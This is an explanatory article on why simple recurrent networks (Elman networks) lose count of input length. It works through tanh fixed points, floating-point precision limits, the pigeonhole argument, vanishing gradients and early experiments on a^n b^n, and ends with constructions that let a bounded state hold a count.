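# Why simple recurrent networks struggle to count input length, and what this says about the limits of recurrent architectures

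## What does it mean for a recurrent network to count the length of its input?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. Recurrent networks were for years the usual tool for text, speech and other sequential data. Transformers, which process all items in parallel, have since replaced them in most language work, though newer recurrent designs have revived interest in them. The hidden state is a recurrent network's only memory of the items it has already read. Counting is a good test of that memory because the network must store a whole number with no upper limit in a hidden state that never grows.

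The simplest counting task uses only one symbol. The network reads a string such as aaaaa and should output 5 at the end. The symbols are all the same, so the only information in the input is its length.

### The simple recurrent network

Every recurrent network applies one fixed function R to each item in turn:

h_t = R(x_t, h_{t-1})

Here x_t is a vector that encodes the item at position t, h_{t-1} is the hidden state before the network reads that item, and h_t is the hidden state afterwards. In a simple recurrent network (SRN, or Elman network), the function takes the form that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write as

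h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)

The hidden state consists of several numbers, one for each "hidden unit". The matrix W holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, and the matrix U holds the weights from the old values of the hidden units to the new ones. The bias vector b adds a constant to each unit at every step. Training adjusts W, U and b, which then stay fixed for every item of every string. The squashing function tanh maps any number into the interval between -1 and 1. A separate output function then turns h_t into an answer, which may be a number, a prediction of the next symbol or a verdict of "accept" or "reject".

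The design comes from Elman (1990), *Finding Structure in Time*, which adapted an earlier network by Michael Jordan. After each step, a set of "context units" receives a copy of the hidden units' values and feeds it back in with the next input. Elman's squashing function ran from 0 to 1 and the context units started at 0.5, whereas the tanh version usually starts from zero.

When all the symbols in a string are identical, W x_t + b is a constant vector c, and the update becomes h_t = tanh(U h_{t-1} + c). The network applies this same function to the previous hidden state once per symbol, so the string's length affects the hidden state only through the number of applications. To report the length, the network needs weights that put the hidden state at a different point after each number of applications, with the points far enough apart for the output function to separate them.

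### Four tasks that share the name "counting"

Researchers use the word for several tasks that place quite different demands on the hidden state.

*Reporting the length* is the task above. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) uses a version with an answer at every step, so the input a a a should produce the output 1 2 3. The network's state must therefore determine the exact count at every step. A network trained only on strings of up to 50 symbols can also fail for a reason unrelated to memory, because it has never had to output "51". Chang and Bisk address this by putting a starting number in front of some strings. A string that starts at 45, for example, takes the output past 50 after a few symbols, so the network can be trained to output every number up to 100 on strings of no more than 50 symbols.

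*Comparing two counts* is what a network must do to recognise the language a^n b^n, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A "language" in this literature is a set of strings, and a network recognises it if it accepts those strings and no others. This language includes aabb but not aab. The network needs to track only how many b's are still to come, not the total length, and it can hold that number in a form from which nobody could recover the length. For example, Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, could not read the current count off the state of their trained network, but once the b's had begun they could tell how many more it would predict.

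A network can score well on this task without counting. Experimenters often train the network to predict the next symbol in a stream of a^n b^n strings, and a network that just repeats its input is wrong only twice per string, at the switch from a to b and at the end. *Recurrent network learning AnBn*, a researcher's recollection of early experiments with an SRN, describes a network that learned to do this and was right about 85% of the time. Even a network that counts cannot predict the switch to b, so almost all the evidence of counting comes from whether the network predicts the end of the string at the right moment and not before.

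The language Dyck-1 requires *counting up and down*. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, define its strings as those that contain one type of bracket, have as many closing brackets as opening ones, and never place a closing bracket before its partner. The network's state must hold the number of brackets currently open. In (()()) that number runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The count can stay low even in a very long string. If the string only repeats (), as in ()()(), the count never goes above 1.

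*Modular counting* keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Chang and Bisk's version counts modulo 10, so after 23 symbols the correct output is 3. The best-known case is PARITY, the set of strings of 0's and 1's with an odd number of 1's. To recognize it, a network only needs to keep track of whether the number of 1's so far is odd or even.

The table applies each task to a string of four symbols.

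| Task | Symbols read so far | What the state must hold | Values it needs as strings grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the length | aaaa | 4 | no limit |
| Comparing two counts | aaab | the b's have begun, and 2 more are due | no limit |
| Counting up and down | (()( | 2 brackets are open | no limit, but set by depth and not by length |
| Counting modulo 3 | aaaa | remainder 1 | three |

### Finite automata and counter machines

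The last column of the table corresponds to a distinction between two kinds of abstract machine. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and input symbol, and the automaton accepts a string if it ends in a state designated as accepting. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) give a two-state automaton for PARITY. It starts in q0, which represents an even number of 1's so far, and changes state on every 1 but not on 0. On the input 110, it moves to q1, returns to q0 and stays there, so it rejects the string, which has two 1's.

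A finite automaton can count up to a fixed limit. One of Elman's original experiments required only this bounded counting. The network read a stream in which the consonants came in random order, but b was always followed by one a, d by two i's and g by three u's. After 200 passes through the training sequence, the SRN predicted the vowels well, and it also predicted when the next consonant was due, though not which one. SRNs generally do well on finite-state tasks like this. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found that an SRN trained on strings from a finite-state grammar can become a perfect recogniser for it.

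No finite automaton can recognise a^n b^n when n has no upper limit. An automaton with k states can't end in a different state for each of the k+1 strings made of one a, two a's, and so on up to k+1 a's. Two of these strings, with i and j a's, must therefore leave it in the same state. If i b's follow, it gives the same result for both, so it either wrongly accepts a^j b^i or wrongly rejects a^i b^i.

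A counter machine fixes this by adding one or more whole-number counters to a finite automaton. In the simple version that Weiss and colleagues define, each input symbol raises a counter by one, lowers it by one, resets it to zero or leaves it alone, and the machine can check only whether a counter is zero. Their machine for a^n b^n has one counter and three states: q_a while it is reading a's, q_b after the b's begin, and q_r, a rejecting state that it never leaves. Each a adds one to the counter and each b subtracts one. An a that arrives after a b sends the machine to q_r. The machine accepts if it finishes in q_b with the counter at zero. On aabb it runs as follows.

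| Symbol | State afterwards | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | q_a | 0 |
| a | q_a | 1 |
| a | q_a | 2 |
| b | q_b | 1 |
| b | q_b | 0 |

The machine accepts aabb. It rejects aab, the first three symbols of that string, because they leave it in q_b with the counter at 1. These three states suffice for every n because only the counter's value grows with n. A second counter extends the method to a^n b^n c^n. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, studies a more general machine whose counters can go up or down by any fixed amount. Such a machine can easily handle a language with twice as many b's as a's by adding two for every a and subtracting one for every b.

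A machine with a perfect counter accepts or rejects its input based only on whether the counter is zero, so it doesn't output a length. A network that has to output the length as a numeral needs both the count and an output function that gives a different result for each count. This is one reason to separate length reporting from a^n b^n tasks when comparing experiments.

### The conditions of the test

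Results about counting depend heavily on how much time and storage the network has. In real-time computation, the network or machine performs one update per input item and answers immediately after the last one. People use recurrent networks this way. Merrill notes that a machine with two counters can compute anything a computer can if it has unlimited time, but far less in real time.

Finite precision means that the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits. This rules out mathematical constructions that store unlimited information in the digits of one number. Strictly speaking, it also makes any recurrent network a finite automaton, since d numbers of p bits each have at most 2^(dp) combinations. But a single number in the common 32-bit format can take about two billion values between -1 and 1, so an SRN that loses count after a few dozen symbols has not run out of values.

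Length generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in the training data. Studies differ widely in how much longer their test inputs are. Chang and Bisk train on up to 50 symbols and test on 51 to 100. El-Naggar and colleagues train on up to 50 brackets and then test at 1,000. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026), the training strings have at most 40 brackets and the test strings up to 2,560, but the brackets come in 30 types and never nest more than five deep, so a large finite automaton could handle such strings at any length. A test on much longer inputs therefore gives evidence about unbounded counting only if the count also goes beyond its range in training.

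### What a network can represent and what training finds

An architecture can represent a counter if some choice of weights makes it count exactly. Training may not find such weights when it starts from random ones and uses only short examples. The LSTM is a recurrent network with an additional memory that no squashing function bounds, and Weiss and colleagues describe settings with which it counts exactly. But when El-Naggar and colleagues trained ten LSTMs on Dyck-1, all ten were almost perfect on strings of up to 100 brackets, and none processed a single string of 1,000 without an error.

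Training can fail even when it starts from the right weights. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with networks that already solved a^n b^n and Dyck-1 perfectly. Further training by gradient descent, the standard method, moved the weights away from that solution and made the networks worse on the test strings. A trained network's failure is therefore weak evidence about what its architecture can represent. Success at twice the training length is equally weak evidence that a network can count without limit.

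A program can count its input with one variable and one addition per symbol, and it works the same way at length 1,000 as at length 10. SRNs trained on short strings do not generalize as reliably. Wiles and Elman trained 20 of them, each with two hidden units, on a^n b^n with n up to 11. The best one reached n = 18. With more training, the networks that had gone beyond 11 lost the ability, and many fell back on repeating their input. Small adjustments by hand to the best network's recurrent weights took it to n = 85, so two hidden units could count much further than training had taken them.

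Some SRNs do count longer strings correctly. Chang and Bisk's SRNs, which were much larger, scored 100% on strings of 51 to 100 symbols, both when they reported the length from a given starting number and when they counted modulo 10 (these are the best of five training runs). Size matters for other recurrent networks too. In *baseVultra* (2026), which introduces a new recurrent design, an LSTM with 16 hidden units scored 0.69 on the hardest extrapolation test of a counting task, and one with 32 units scored 0.999. How far a network counts depends on its size, on the task and on how much longer the test strings are, whereas the programmer's counter works at any length until its integers overflow. An SRN can also update its state once per symbol and has billions of values to put there, so it is puzzling that its count so often holds only near the lengths it was trained on.

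## Why does a simple recurrent network lose count?

An SRN can count a repeated symbol only while each new symbol moves its state to a clearly different place. A network with one hidden unit is small enough to analyze by hand.

### A single unit that adds 0.1 per symbol

A simple example is the update h_t = tanh(h_{t-1} + 0.1), starting from h_0 = 0. The recurrent weight is 1, and the symbol and bias together contribute 0.1. Without the tanh, the network would count perfectly, because the state would go 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and the length would be ten times the state. With the tanh, the state takes the following values.

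| Symbols read | State without tanh | State with tanh | Gap from the previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.0997 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1971 | 0.0974 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2886 | 0.0916 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3702 | 0.0816 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4383 | 0.0682 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4917 | 0.0534 |

Near zero, tanh hardly changes its input, so the first steps are almost 0.1 long. As the state grows, tanh reduces its input by more, so the steps get shorter. At a state of about 0.612, the reduction cancels the added 0.1, since tanh(0.712) is about 0.612. This is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. The count approaches it from below and never passes it. A different constant input would only move the fixed point. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) proves that a tanh unit with a recurrent weight between 0 and 1 has exactly one fixed point for any constant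 input.

The slope of tanh determines how fast the gaps shrink. Where tanh outputs h, its slope is 1 - h², so each new symbol multiplies the gap between the states for neighbouring counts by roughly that amount. Near the fixed point, the factor is 1 - 0.612², or about 0.63. The states for 10 and 11 symbols are 0.008 apart, and those for 20 and 21 symbols are 0.00008 apart.

Eventually the states after n and n+1 symbols are too close for the computer to store as different numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits, as *Analysis of Round Off Errors with Reversibility Test as a Dynamical Indicator* (2012) explains. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are therefore 2^-24 apart, or about 0.00000006. The gap between the two states falls below that at n = 36. From about there the stored state stops changing (the details of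 rounding can shift this by a symbol or two), and a string of 50 a's leaves the same state as a string of 50,000. Switching to 64-bit numbers, which have 53 binary digits, only postpones this to about n = 79, because each extra binary digit extends the count by only about one and a half symbols.

Weiss and colleagues point out that training can make the step small enough that every count in the training data falls where tanh is nearly linear, but larger counts fall outside that region.

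The same shrinking is useful when a unit only has to remember which of two states it is in. One example is h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1}), which has a recurrent weight of 2 and no input. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026) covers this kind of map, which has three fixed points for any weight above 1. Repeated application drives every positive start to the upper fixed point and every negative start to the lower one. With a weight of 2, these lie at about 0.957 and -0.957. Near either of them, an error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, so the unit can hold one bit for as long as the input lasts. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, extend the result to units with a bias. If the weight is large enough and the bias lies in a suitable range, the two outer fixed points attract nearby states and the middle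 one repels them. But contraction removes wanted differences between counts along with unwanted errors.

### Settling, cycling and chaos

With several units and a repeated symbol, the state may in the long run settle at a fixed point, enter a cycle or wander chaotically. (It can also circle for ever without exactly repeating, which for counting is much like a very long cycle whose positions gradually crowd together.)

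If a network's state settles to a fixed point, it can hold a count only until it gets there. Settling seems to be common in networks trained on text. In *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020) trained an SRN with 300 hidden units on *Anna Karenina*, then cut off its input and ran it from thousands of random starting states. Every run ended at the same fixed point. Having no input is a special case of constant input, so the network was in the same situation as one reading a repeated symbol. But predicting the next word of a novel gives a network little reason to count, so the result is better evidence of what ordinary training produces than of what an SRN can do.

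When the task does require a count, the state can hold one for a while. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, trained five SRNs with 128 hidden units to read eight symbols and an instruction, repeat the symbols two, three or four times and then stop. The networks received no input while they produced their output, so the state alone had to hold the number of steps left, up to 32. All five stopped at the right step on new test sequences. After subtracting the average state for each output symbol, Dräger could estimate the remaining steps from just two directions in the state space, with an R² between 0.73 and 0.98 depending on the network. The count was bounded, since no instruction asked for more than four copies.

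A network whose state cycles can count indefinitely, but only modulo the length of the cycle. One unit is enough to count modulo 2. If h_t = tanh(-2h_{t-1}) and the state starts at 0.5, the next states are -0.76, 0.91 and -0.95, and they soon alternate between -0.957 and 0.957. The sign gives the parity of the input length, and it stays correct for strings of any length because the update contracts towards these two values.

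Ring's *RCC Cannot Compute Certain FSA, Even with Arbitrary Transfer Functions* cites a 1995 proof by Giles and colleagues that a sigmoid unit connected only to itself either converges or alternates between two values when its input is constant. If the recurrent weight is positive, a larger state always leads to a larger next state, so the sequence of states can only move in one direction until it converges. If the weight is negative, a larger state leads to a smaller next state but a larger one two steps later, so the states at even positions converge, and so do the states at odd positions.

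Longer cycles require units that feed into each other. Let the first unit's new value be tanh(-2 times the second unit's old value), and the second unit's new value be tanh(2 times the first unit's old value). If the units start at (0.5, 0.5), their signs change as follows.

| Symbols read | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | + |
| 1 | - | + |
| 2 | - | - |
| 3 | + | - |
| 4 | + | + |

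This network counts modulo 4, and small errors again die out.

In a chaotic network, the state never settles or repeats, and tiny differences between states grow. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, ran a two-unit LSTM with random weights and no input, starting from two states that differed by one part in ten million. The two runs agreed at first but diverged strongly after about 50 steps. They also found chaos in a 228-unit LSTM trained on text, once they removed its input, and they say that SRNs can behave the same way. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou reproduced chaos with weights from earlier work but saw none in the networks they trained themselves, so it's unclear how often chaos arises in practice.

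In exact arithmetic, a chaotic network gives every length its own state, but those states are hard to decode into a count. The states for 30 and 31 symbols may lie at opposite ends of the space while those for 30 and 95 nearly coincide. A linear output function can't convert such scattered states into counts because it divides the space with flat boundaries. A more complicated function could memorise the states for the lengths in its training data, but it couldn't use them to predict where the state for the next length falls. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic also introduces errors of about one part in ten million, which chaos amplifies, so two computers that round differently could soon produce different counts.

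### The pigeonhole argument

Real computers do arithmetic with finite precision. This makes every recurrent network they run a finite automaton (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, 2025), so none can count without limit. The pigeonhole argument shows what such a network can keep instead of an unlimited count.

Call the number of possible states S, and let the network read S copies of the symbol a.

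1. Including the starting state, the network passes through S + 1 states, h_0 to h_S.
2. There are only S different states, so two of these must be equal. Let h_j be the first state that repeats an earlier one, h_i.
3. The next state depends only on the current state and the symbol, and the symbol is always a. So h_{i+1} equals h_{j+1}, h_{i+2} equals h_{j+2}, and so on without end.
4. From position i onwards, the states therefore repeat every p = j - i symbols.

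Suppose i is 5 and p is 3. The network then has a separate state for each length from 0 to 4. From length 5 onwards it keeps only the remainder modulo 3, so strings of 5, 8 and 11 symbols all leave it in the same state. No output function can give different outputs for these lengths, because it receives the same numbers in all three cases. If p is 1, the state stops changing once the length reaches i. If i is 0, the network counts modulo p from the first symbol. Any such network can keep only a bounded count followed by a remainder, and the two parts together use at most S states.

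The argument doesn't depend on tanh. It applies equally to a laptop or an LSTM with 32-bit numbers, so it can't explain why an SRN loses count sooner than an LSTM.

### Why finiteness does not explain a failure at 40 symbols

The bound is also far too high to explain an early failure. Counting to 40 takes 41 states, and even a single 32-bit unit can take about two billion values, but the unit that adds 0.1 reaches fewer than 40 of them.

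No update is likely to visit all the available states, not even a chaotic map, which spreads its states widely. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, notes that every computed orbit of a chaotic map is periodic and that the longest cycle grows only as the square root of the number of available floating-point values. For two billion values, the square root is about 46,000. In *Global Orbit Patterns for Dynamical Systems On Finite Sets* (2009), a well-known chaotic map was run in 64-bit arithmetic from 1,000 random starts. Of these, 596 ended at one fixed point and the other 404 entered the same cycle of 15,784,521 steps. That cycle length is tiny next to the number of 64-bit values, but still far above 40.

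The form of the SRN's update also rules out some efficient ways to store a count in its states. One is to write the count in binary, with each unit positive for 1 and negative for 0, so that ten units could count to 1,023. Weiss and colleagues prove that an SRN cannot run such a counter with three or more digits if one symbol raises the count and another lowers it. Before the squashing, each symbol adds its own fixed vector to the same weighted sum of the old state. So whichever symbol gives the middle digit's unit a higher value from one state must do so from every state. Starting from 1 (001), counting up gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must give the higher value. Starting from 3 (011), counting up gives 100 and counting down gives 010, so the "down" symbol must give the higher value. No weights satisfy both. The proof does not exclude every other way of spreading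 a count over several units.

So a failure at length 40 has three other explanations: the gaps between counts shrink, the output function can't resolve small gaps, and training doesn't find weights that avoid these problems.

**Shrinking gaps.** In a larger network, the matrix U first mixes and stretches the difference between two states, and the tanh then shrinks it by a different amount for each unit. If the shrinking outweighs the stretching, neighbouring counts merge as they do in the one-unit example. In the networks that counted down to a stop, Dräger found that the recurrent weights expanded the difference between runs with different numbers of copies left, and the tanh reduced it again. When Dräger recalculated how that difference would develop without the tanh's shrinking, none of the resulting outputs matched the network's real ones. With the right shrinking factors assigned to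 the wrong units, 1% matched. A network can keep its counts apart for some time, but only with weights that fit the particular path its state takes.

The difference between the states for n and n+1 symbols can become too small for the output function to use long before the stored numbers become identical. Suppose a linear output's score should rise by 1 with each added symbol. In the one-unit example, this requires a weight of about 125 between 10 and 11 symbols, about 13,000 between 20 and 21, and about 1.4 million between 30 and 31. A weight that large also magnifies every rounding error in the state. An output function that can only resolve differences of 0.01 cannot separate 10 from 11.

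Dave and colleagues apply this reasoning to the LSTM, whose output passes through a tanh even though its internal counter does not. Once successive outputs differ by less than the classifier can resolve, the classifier cannot recover the count, even if the internal counter still holds it. They trained LSTMs to recognise a^n b^n c^n on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Average accuracy was 99.3% when the incorrect strings were random, but 74.4% when they were near misses, such as strings with one b too many. LSTMs with random recurrent weights, with only the classifier trained, scored 74.5% on the near misses. So on average, training the recurrent layer did not help with the strings that require an exact count, and this did not show in the test with random strings.

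Some SRNs, like Wiles and Elman's best network, have the capacity to count much further than they learn to in training. This shortfall is partly due to how gradient descent handles long sequences.

### Vanishing gradients

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, and a weight's effect at an early step reaches the final output only through all the later states. The calculation therefore multiplies together one slope for each step in between. If the slopes are mostly below 1, the product quickly becomes tiny, which is called the vanishing gradient problem.

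In the one-unit network, the slopes are the same values of 1 - h² that shrink the gaps. A small change in the starting state changes the state after 10 symbols by about a tenth as much, after 20 by about a thousandth, and after 40 by less than a ten-millionth. If the network gives the wrong answer at symbol 40, the correction to its weights comes almost entirely from the last several steps, when the states for neighbouring counts are nearly identical, and hardly at all from the early steps, when they were still far apart.

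Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) prove a general version of this in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*. If a recurrent network converges to a stable fixed point or a stable cycle, the influence of an early state on a late one vanishes exponentially. If the network is chaotic, that influence grows exponentially for almost every starting state, and so do the gradients, which makes training unstable. The result covers LSTMs and GRUs as well as SRNs. The stable behaviour that protects a remembered state from errors therefore also keeps gradient descent from learning from what happened many steps ago.

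*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) treats difficulty in learning over long spans and a lack of capacity to hold the count as separate shortcomings of the SRN. They are easy to confuse because the same slopes appear in both, but either can occur without the other. Even with weights set by hand, which involves no gradient, the one-unit network's state stops changing after about 36 symbols. The GRU has gates that ease the vanishing gradient problem, but its state stays between -1 and 1, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that it cannot count without limit either. Wiles and Elman's network had the capacity to hold the count, but training failed to use it.

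## How far can a count be stretched inside a bounded state?

The number of counts that fit between -1 and 1 depends on how the weights encode them. A unit that adds 0.1 per symbol is a poor design, and hand-chosen weights can fit many more counts.

### Tiny equal steps

An obvious improvement is a smaller step. Call it s, so that the update is h_t = tanh(h_{t-1} + s), again starting from zero. For small x, tanh(x) is roughly x - x³/3. After k symbols the state is close to ks, so the tanh removes about (ks)³/3 at that point. Over N symbols these losses add up to

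(s³/3)(1³ + 2³ + ... + N³) ≈ s³N⁴/12

because the first N cubes sum to about N⁴/4. One count is worth s, so dividing by s gives the loss in counts:

lost counts ≈ s²N⁴/12

The formula holds while the loss is small compared with N. A linear output rounded to the nearest whole number gives the right length as long as the loss is below one half, which requires s to be less than about 2.45/N².

| Count to reach | Largest step | State at the end | Output weight (1/s) |
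|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0245 | 0.245 | 41 |
| 100 | 0.000245 | 0.0245 | 4,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000245 | 0.00245 | 410,000 |

Counting ten times as far takes a step a hundred times smaller, and the count occupies an ever smaller part of the interval.

If all the symbols are the same, the loss depends only on the string's length, so a more complicated output function could correct for it. That doesn't work when the count goes up and down. A unit at count k loses about s²k³/3 of a count at every symbol, including those that lower the count. The total loss depends on how long the string stays at high counts, so two strings with the same number of open brackets can leave the unit in different states.

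Rounding can help a unit count. Below about 0.0003, tanh(x) differs from x by less than half the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers, so software that rounds tanh correctly returns x itself. With a step of 2^-40, a single unit can then count exactly, up or down, as far as 2^24, or about 16.8 million, which is the limit set by the format's 24 significant binary digits. Such a counter is impractical because reading it takes an output weight of about a trillion, and a disturbance of about a trillionth shifts the count by one.

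### Halving and doubling

A network can also multiply instead of adding. Suppose each a halves the state and each b doubles it. If the state starts at 1, it is 2^-n after n a's, and n b's bring it back to 1. The output only has to detect when the state has returned to 1.

The range depends on the point the state shrinks towards. Floating-point numbers are packed more densely near zero, and the smallest positive 32-bit number is 2^-149, so a state that starts at 1 stays above zero for 149 halvings (126 on hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero). The numbers aren't packed this way around other points. If a state keeps halving its distance from a fixed point between 0.5 and 1, it becomes equal to that point after about 24 symbols, because 32-bit numbers have only 24 binary digits of precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two limits are 1,074 and about 53.

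A well-known construction for storing a stack of symbols in one number has the same problem. To push a zero, it replaces the number g with g/4 + 1/4, which brings g four times closer to 1/3. Weiss and colleagues estimate that 32-bit precision allows roughly 15 pushes. Each push uses two binary digits, so the 24 digits of precision in a 32-bit floating-point number strictly allow only 12.

A factor closer to 1 allows more counts with the same number of digits. If each a multiplies the distance by 0.9, it takes 6.6 symbols to halve it, so 24 digits are enough for about 158 counts instead of 24. But neighbouring counts then differ by only a tenth of the distance, and the factors for a and b must match more closely. If these factors are λ and μ, then n a's and n b's multiply the distance by (λμ)^n, which stays at 1 only if μ is exactly 1/λ. The tanh does little harm here because it distorts only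 the steps at which the distance is large, and it distorts them in nearly the same way for every n.

A single SRN unit cannot halve its state when it reads a and double it when it reads b, because its recurrent weight is the same for both symbols. (A GRU can divide its state by setting a gate to a fraction, as Weiss and colleagues note, but it can't reverse the division the same way.) In an SRN, the symbol only changes the constant inside the squashing function, but that constant can move the unit to a steeper or flatter part of the curve, where the slope determines whether differences grow or shrink.

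### What small networks learned in the 1990s

Wiles and Elman found that both units in their networks oscillated, although they had expected one unit's value to rise or fall steadily as the network read more a's. A squashing function kept each unit's value between 0 and 1. During the a's, one unit was saturated while the other jumped from side to side of a fixed point, landing closer each time. The first b switched their roles. The previously saturated unit then started near a point that repelled it and swung more widely at each b, until it crossed the boundary at which the output predicts the next a. More a's left the state closer to the first fixed point, so this unit started closer to the repelling point and took more b's to escape. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

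Wiles, Blair and Bodén give figures for one such network in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. Each *a* multiplies the state's displacement from the point (0.44, 0.03) by about -0.775, and each *b* multiplies its displacement from (0.05, 0.41) by about -1.36. Because both factors are negative, the state oscillates around each point. The product of the factors is about 1.05, while an exact counter would need 1. This network uses the multiplying scheme, with fixed points well away from zero.

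*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language in a Recurrent Neural Network* (1995) compares four two-unit networks. It describes two of them in detail, both trained on strings up to n = 11.

| Longest n handled | Factor per a | Factor per b | Factor per b for an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 4.14 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 2.45 |
| 16 | -0.7095 | -1.455 | -1.409 |
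| 25 | -0.637 | -1.536 | -1.57 |

The two networks with nearly matching factors went beyond n = 11, and the other two did not master all the training lengths. The network that reached n = 8 worked more like an ordinary counter, because one unit's activation fell steadily during the a's and the other's fell steadily during the b's. The two units' steps did not match, and after nine a's the network predicted the end of the string at the eighth b.

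A rough calculation indicates how quickly a small mismatch adds up. In the network that reached 16, each b undoes slightly more than one a, so each a is worth only 0.915 of a b. The shortfall reaches one b after about 12 a's. In the network that reached 25, each a is worth 1.05 b's, and the excess reaches one b after about 20. The calculation puts the networks in the right order, but it is crude because the factors apply only close to the fixed points. By the same reasoning, the network with factors -0.775 and -1.36 should fail within six a's, but it handles eight.

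In addition to matching factors, the network needs the switch from a to b to put the state at the right distance from the repelling point. This requires the point that the a's approach to lie on the line along which the b's pull the state inwards. Otherwise the switch adds a displacement unrelated to the count. The network that reached 16 met both conditions closely enough to handle some strings of a kind it had never seen, in which a's and b's behave like opening and closing brackets. One was aabaabbb, where the count runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

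In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues analysed about 200 two-unit networks that had trained on n up to 10 and worked for n up to 12, and found that all of them oscillated. A network can in principle solve the task by moving steadily towards and away from fixed points, but training never produced one that generalised in that way. They also found that a unit fits in the most oscillations when its factor is close to -1, with a magnitude slightly below 1 for the a's, so that the oscillation converges, and slightly above 1 for the b's, so that it diverges. Such weights are hard to reach and keep because they lie close to a boundary where the network's behaviour changes abruptly.

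Wiles and colleagues report that a network trained by hill climbing instead of gradient descent reached n = 49. Hill climbing tries small random changes to the weights and keeps those that improve the predictions. Wiles and Elman got further, to n = 85, by adjusting weights by hand.

The same mechanism extends to a^n b^n c^n. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, described the a^n b^n solution as a counter built from movements through state space. Boden and Wiles (2000), in *Context-free and context-sensitive dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied how several such movements can fit together. While the b's arrive, the state moves away from a fixed point in one direction, which counts off the a's, and towards it in another, which prepares the count for the c's. In one trained network, a variant in which the input and the state multiply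 each other, the contraction and expansion factors were -0.725 for a and -1.42 for b when matching b's to a's, and -0.762 for b and -1.34 for c when matching c's to b's. Ordinary SRNs with three hidden units learned the task by hill climbing but apparently not by gradient descent.

All these counters depend on very small distances. In the network that reached n = 25, the distance from the fixed point shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size over 25 a's. Noise larger than that would erase the count. Wiles and colleagues point out that noise makes such a network more likely to make mistakes as strings get longer, whereas a digital counter works perfectly until it overflows.

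### Digits spread over several units

Storing the count as binary digits in the signs of the units would be much more efficient, but Weiss and colleagues proved that an SRN cannot do this when one symbol raises the count and another lowers it.

Each of the two symbols adds a constant to a unit's input, p for "up" and q for "down". The middle digit requires p > q at count 1 but p < q at count 3. Neither condition involves the old state, so extra information in other units cannot resolve the contradiction.

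Weiss and colleagues also argue against a binary counter with only an "up" symbol. Their argument assumes that the network has only three units, with values of exactly -1 or 1. The states for 3 and 4 are then (-1, 1, 1) and (1, -1, -1), which are opposites. The matrix U turns them into opposite vectors, and the network adds the same constant for "up" to each, so the two results sum to twice that constant. The next counts, 4 and 5, are 100 and 101 in binary. Both have a middle digit of 0, so the constant's middle entry must be negative. But the states for 1 and 6 are also opposites, and they lead to 2 and 7, which are 010 and 111. Both have a middle digit of 1, so the same entry must be positive. This argument is weaker than the one for two symbols. It fails if the network has helper units, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, and it needs exact opposites, which tanh outputs need not be.

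The two-symbol argument applies to any code that gives each count its own fixed pattern of signs, not only to binary. The counts that follow "up" and "down" are always two apart, and p is either greater than q or not, so a unit's sign can change in only one direction as the count goes through 0, 2, 4 and so on. It can therefore change only once along the even numbers, and likewise along the odd numbers. With d units, there are at most d + 1 patterns for the even counts and d + 1 for the odd ones, so ten units can distinguish at most 22 counts in this way.

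One unit per count does work. Let unit j be positive when the count is at least j and negative otherwise. For "up", its new value is

tanh(5 × (left neighbour + right neighbour + 1))

and for "down" the +1 becomes -1. (The first unit treats its missing neighbour as 1, and the last unit treats its missing neighbour as -1.) If the count is well above j, both neighbours are positive and the unit stays positive. If it is well below j, both are negative and the unit stays negative. When the count is at j or j - 1, the neighbours cancel and the symbol decides. The symbol changes only a constant, so this is a valid SRN. It can count up and down to 100 with 100 units, on strings of any length, because the tanh pushes every unit back towards -1 or 1 at each step and so removes small errors.

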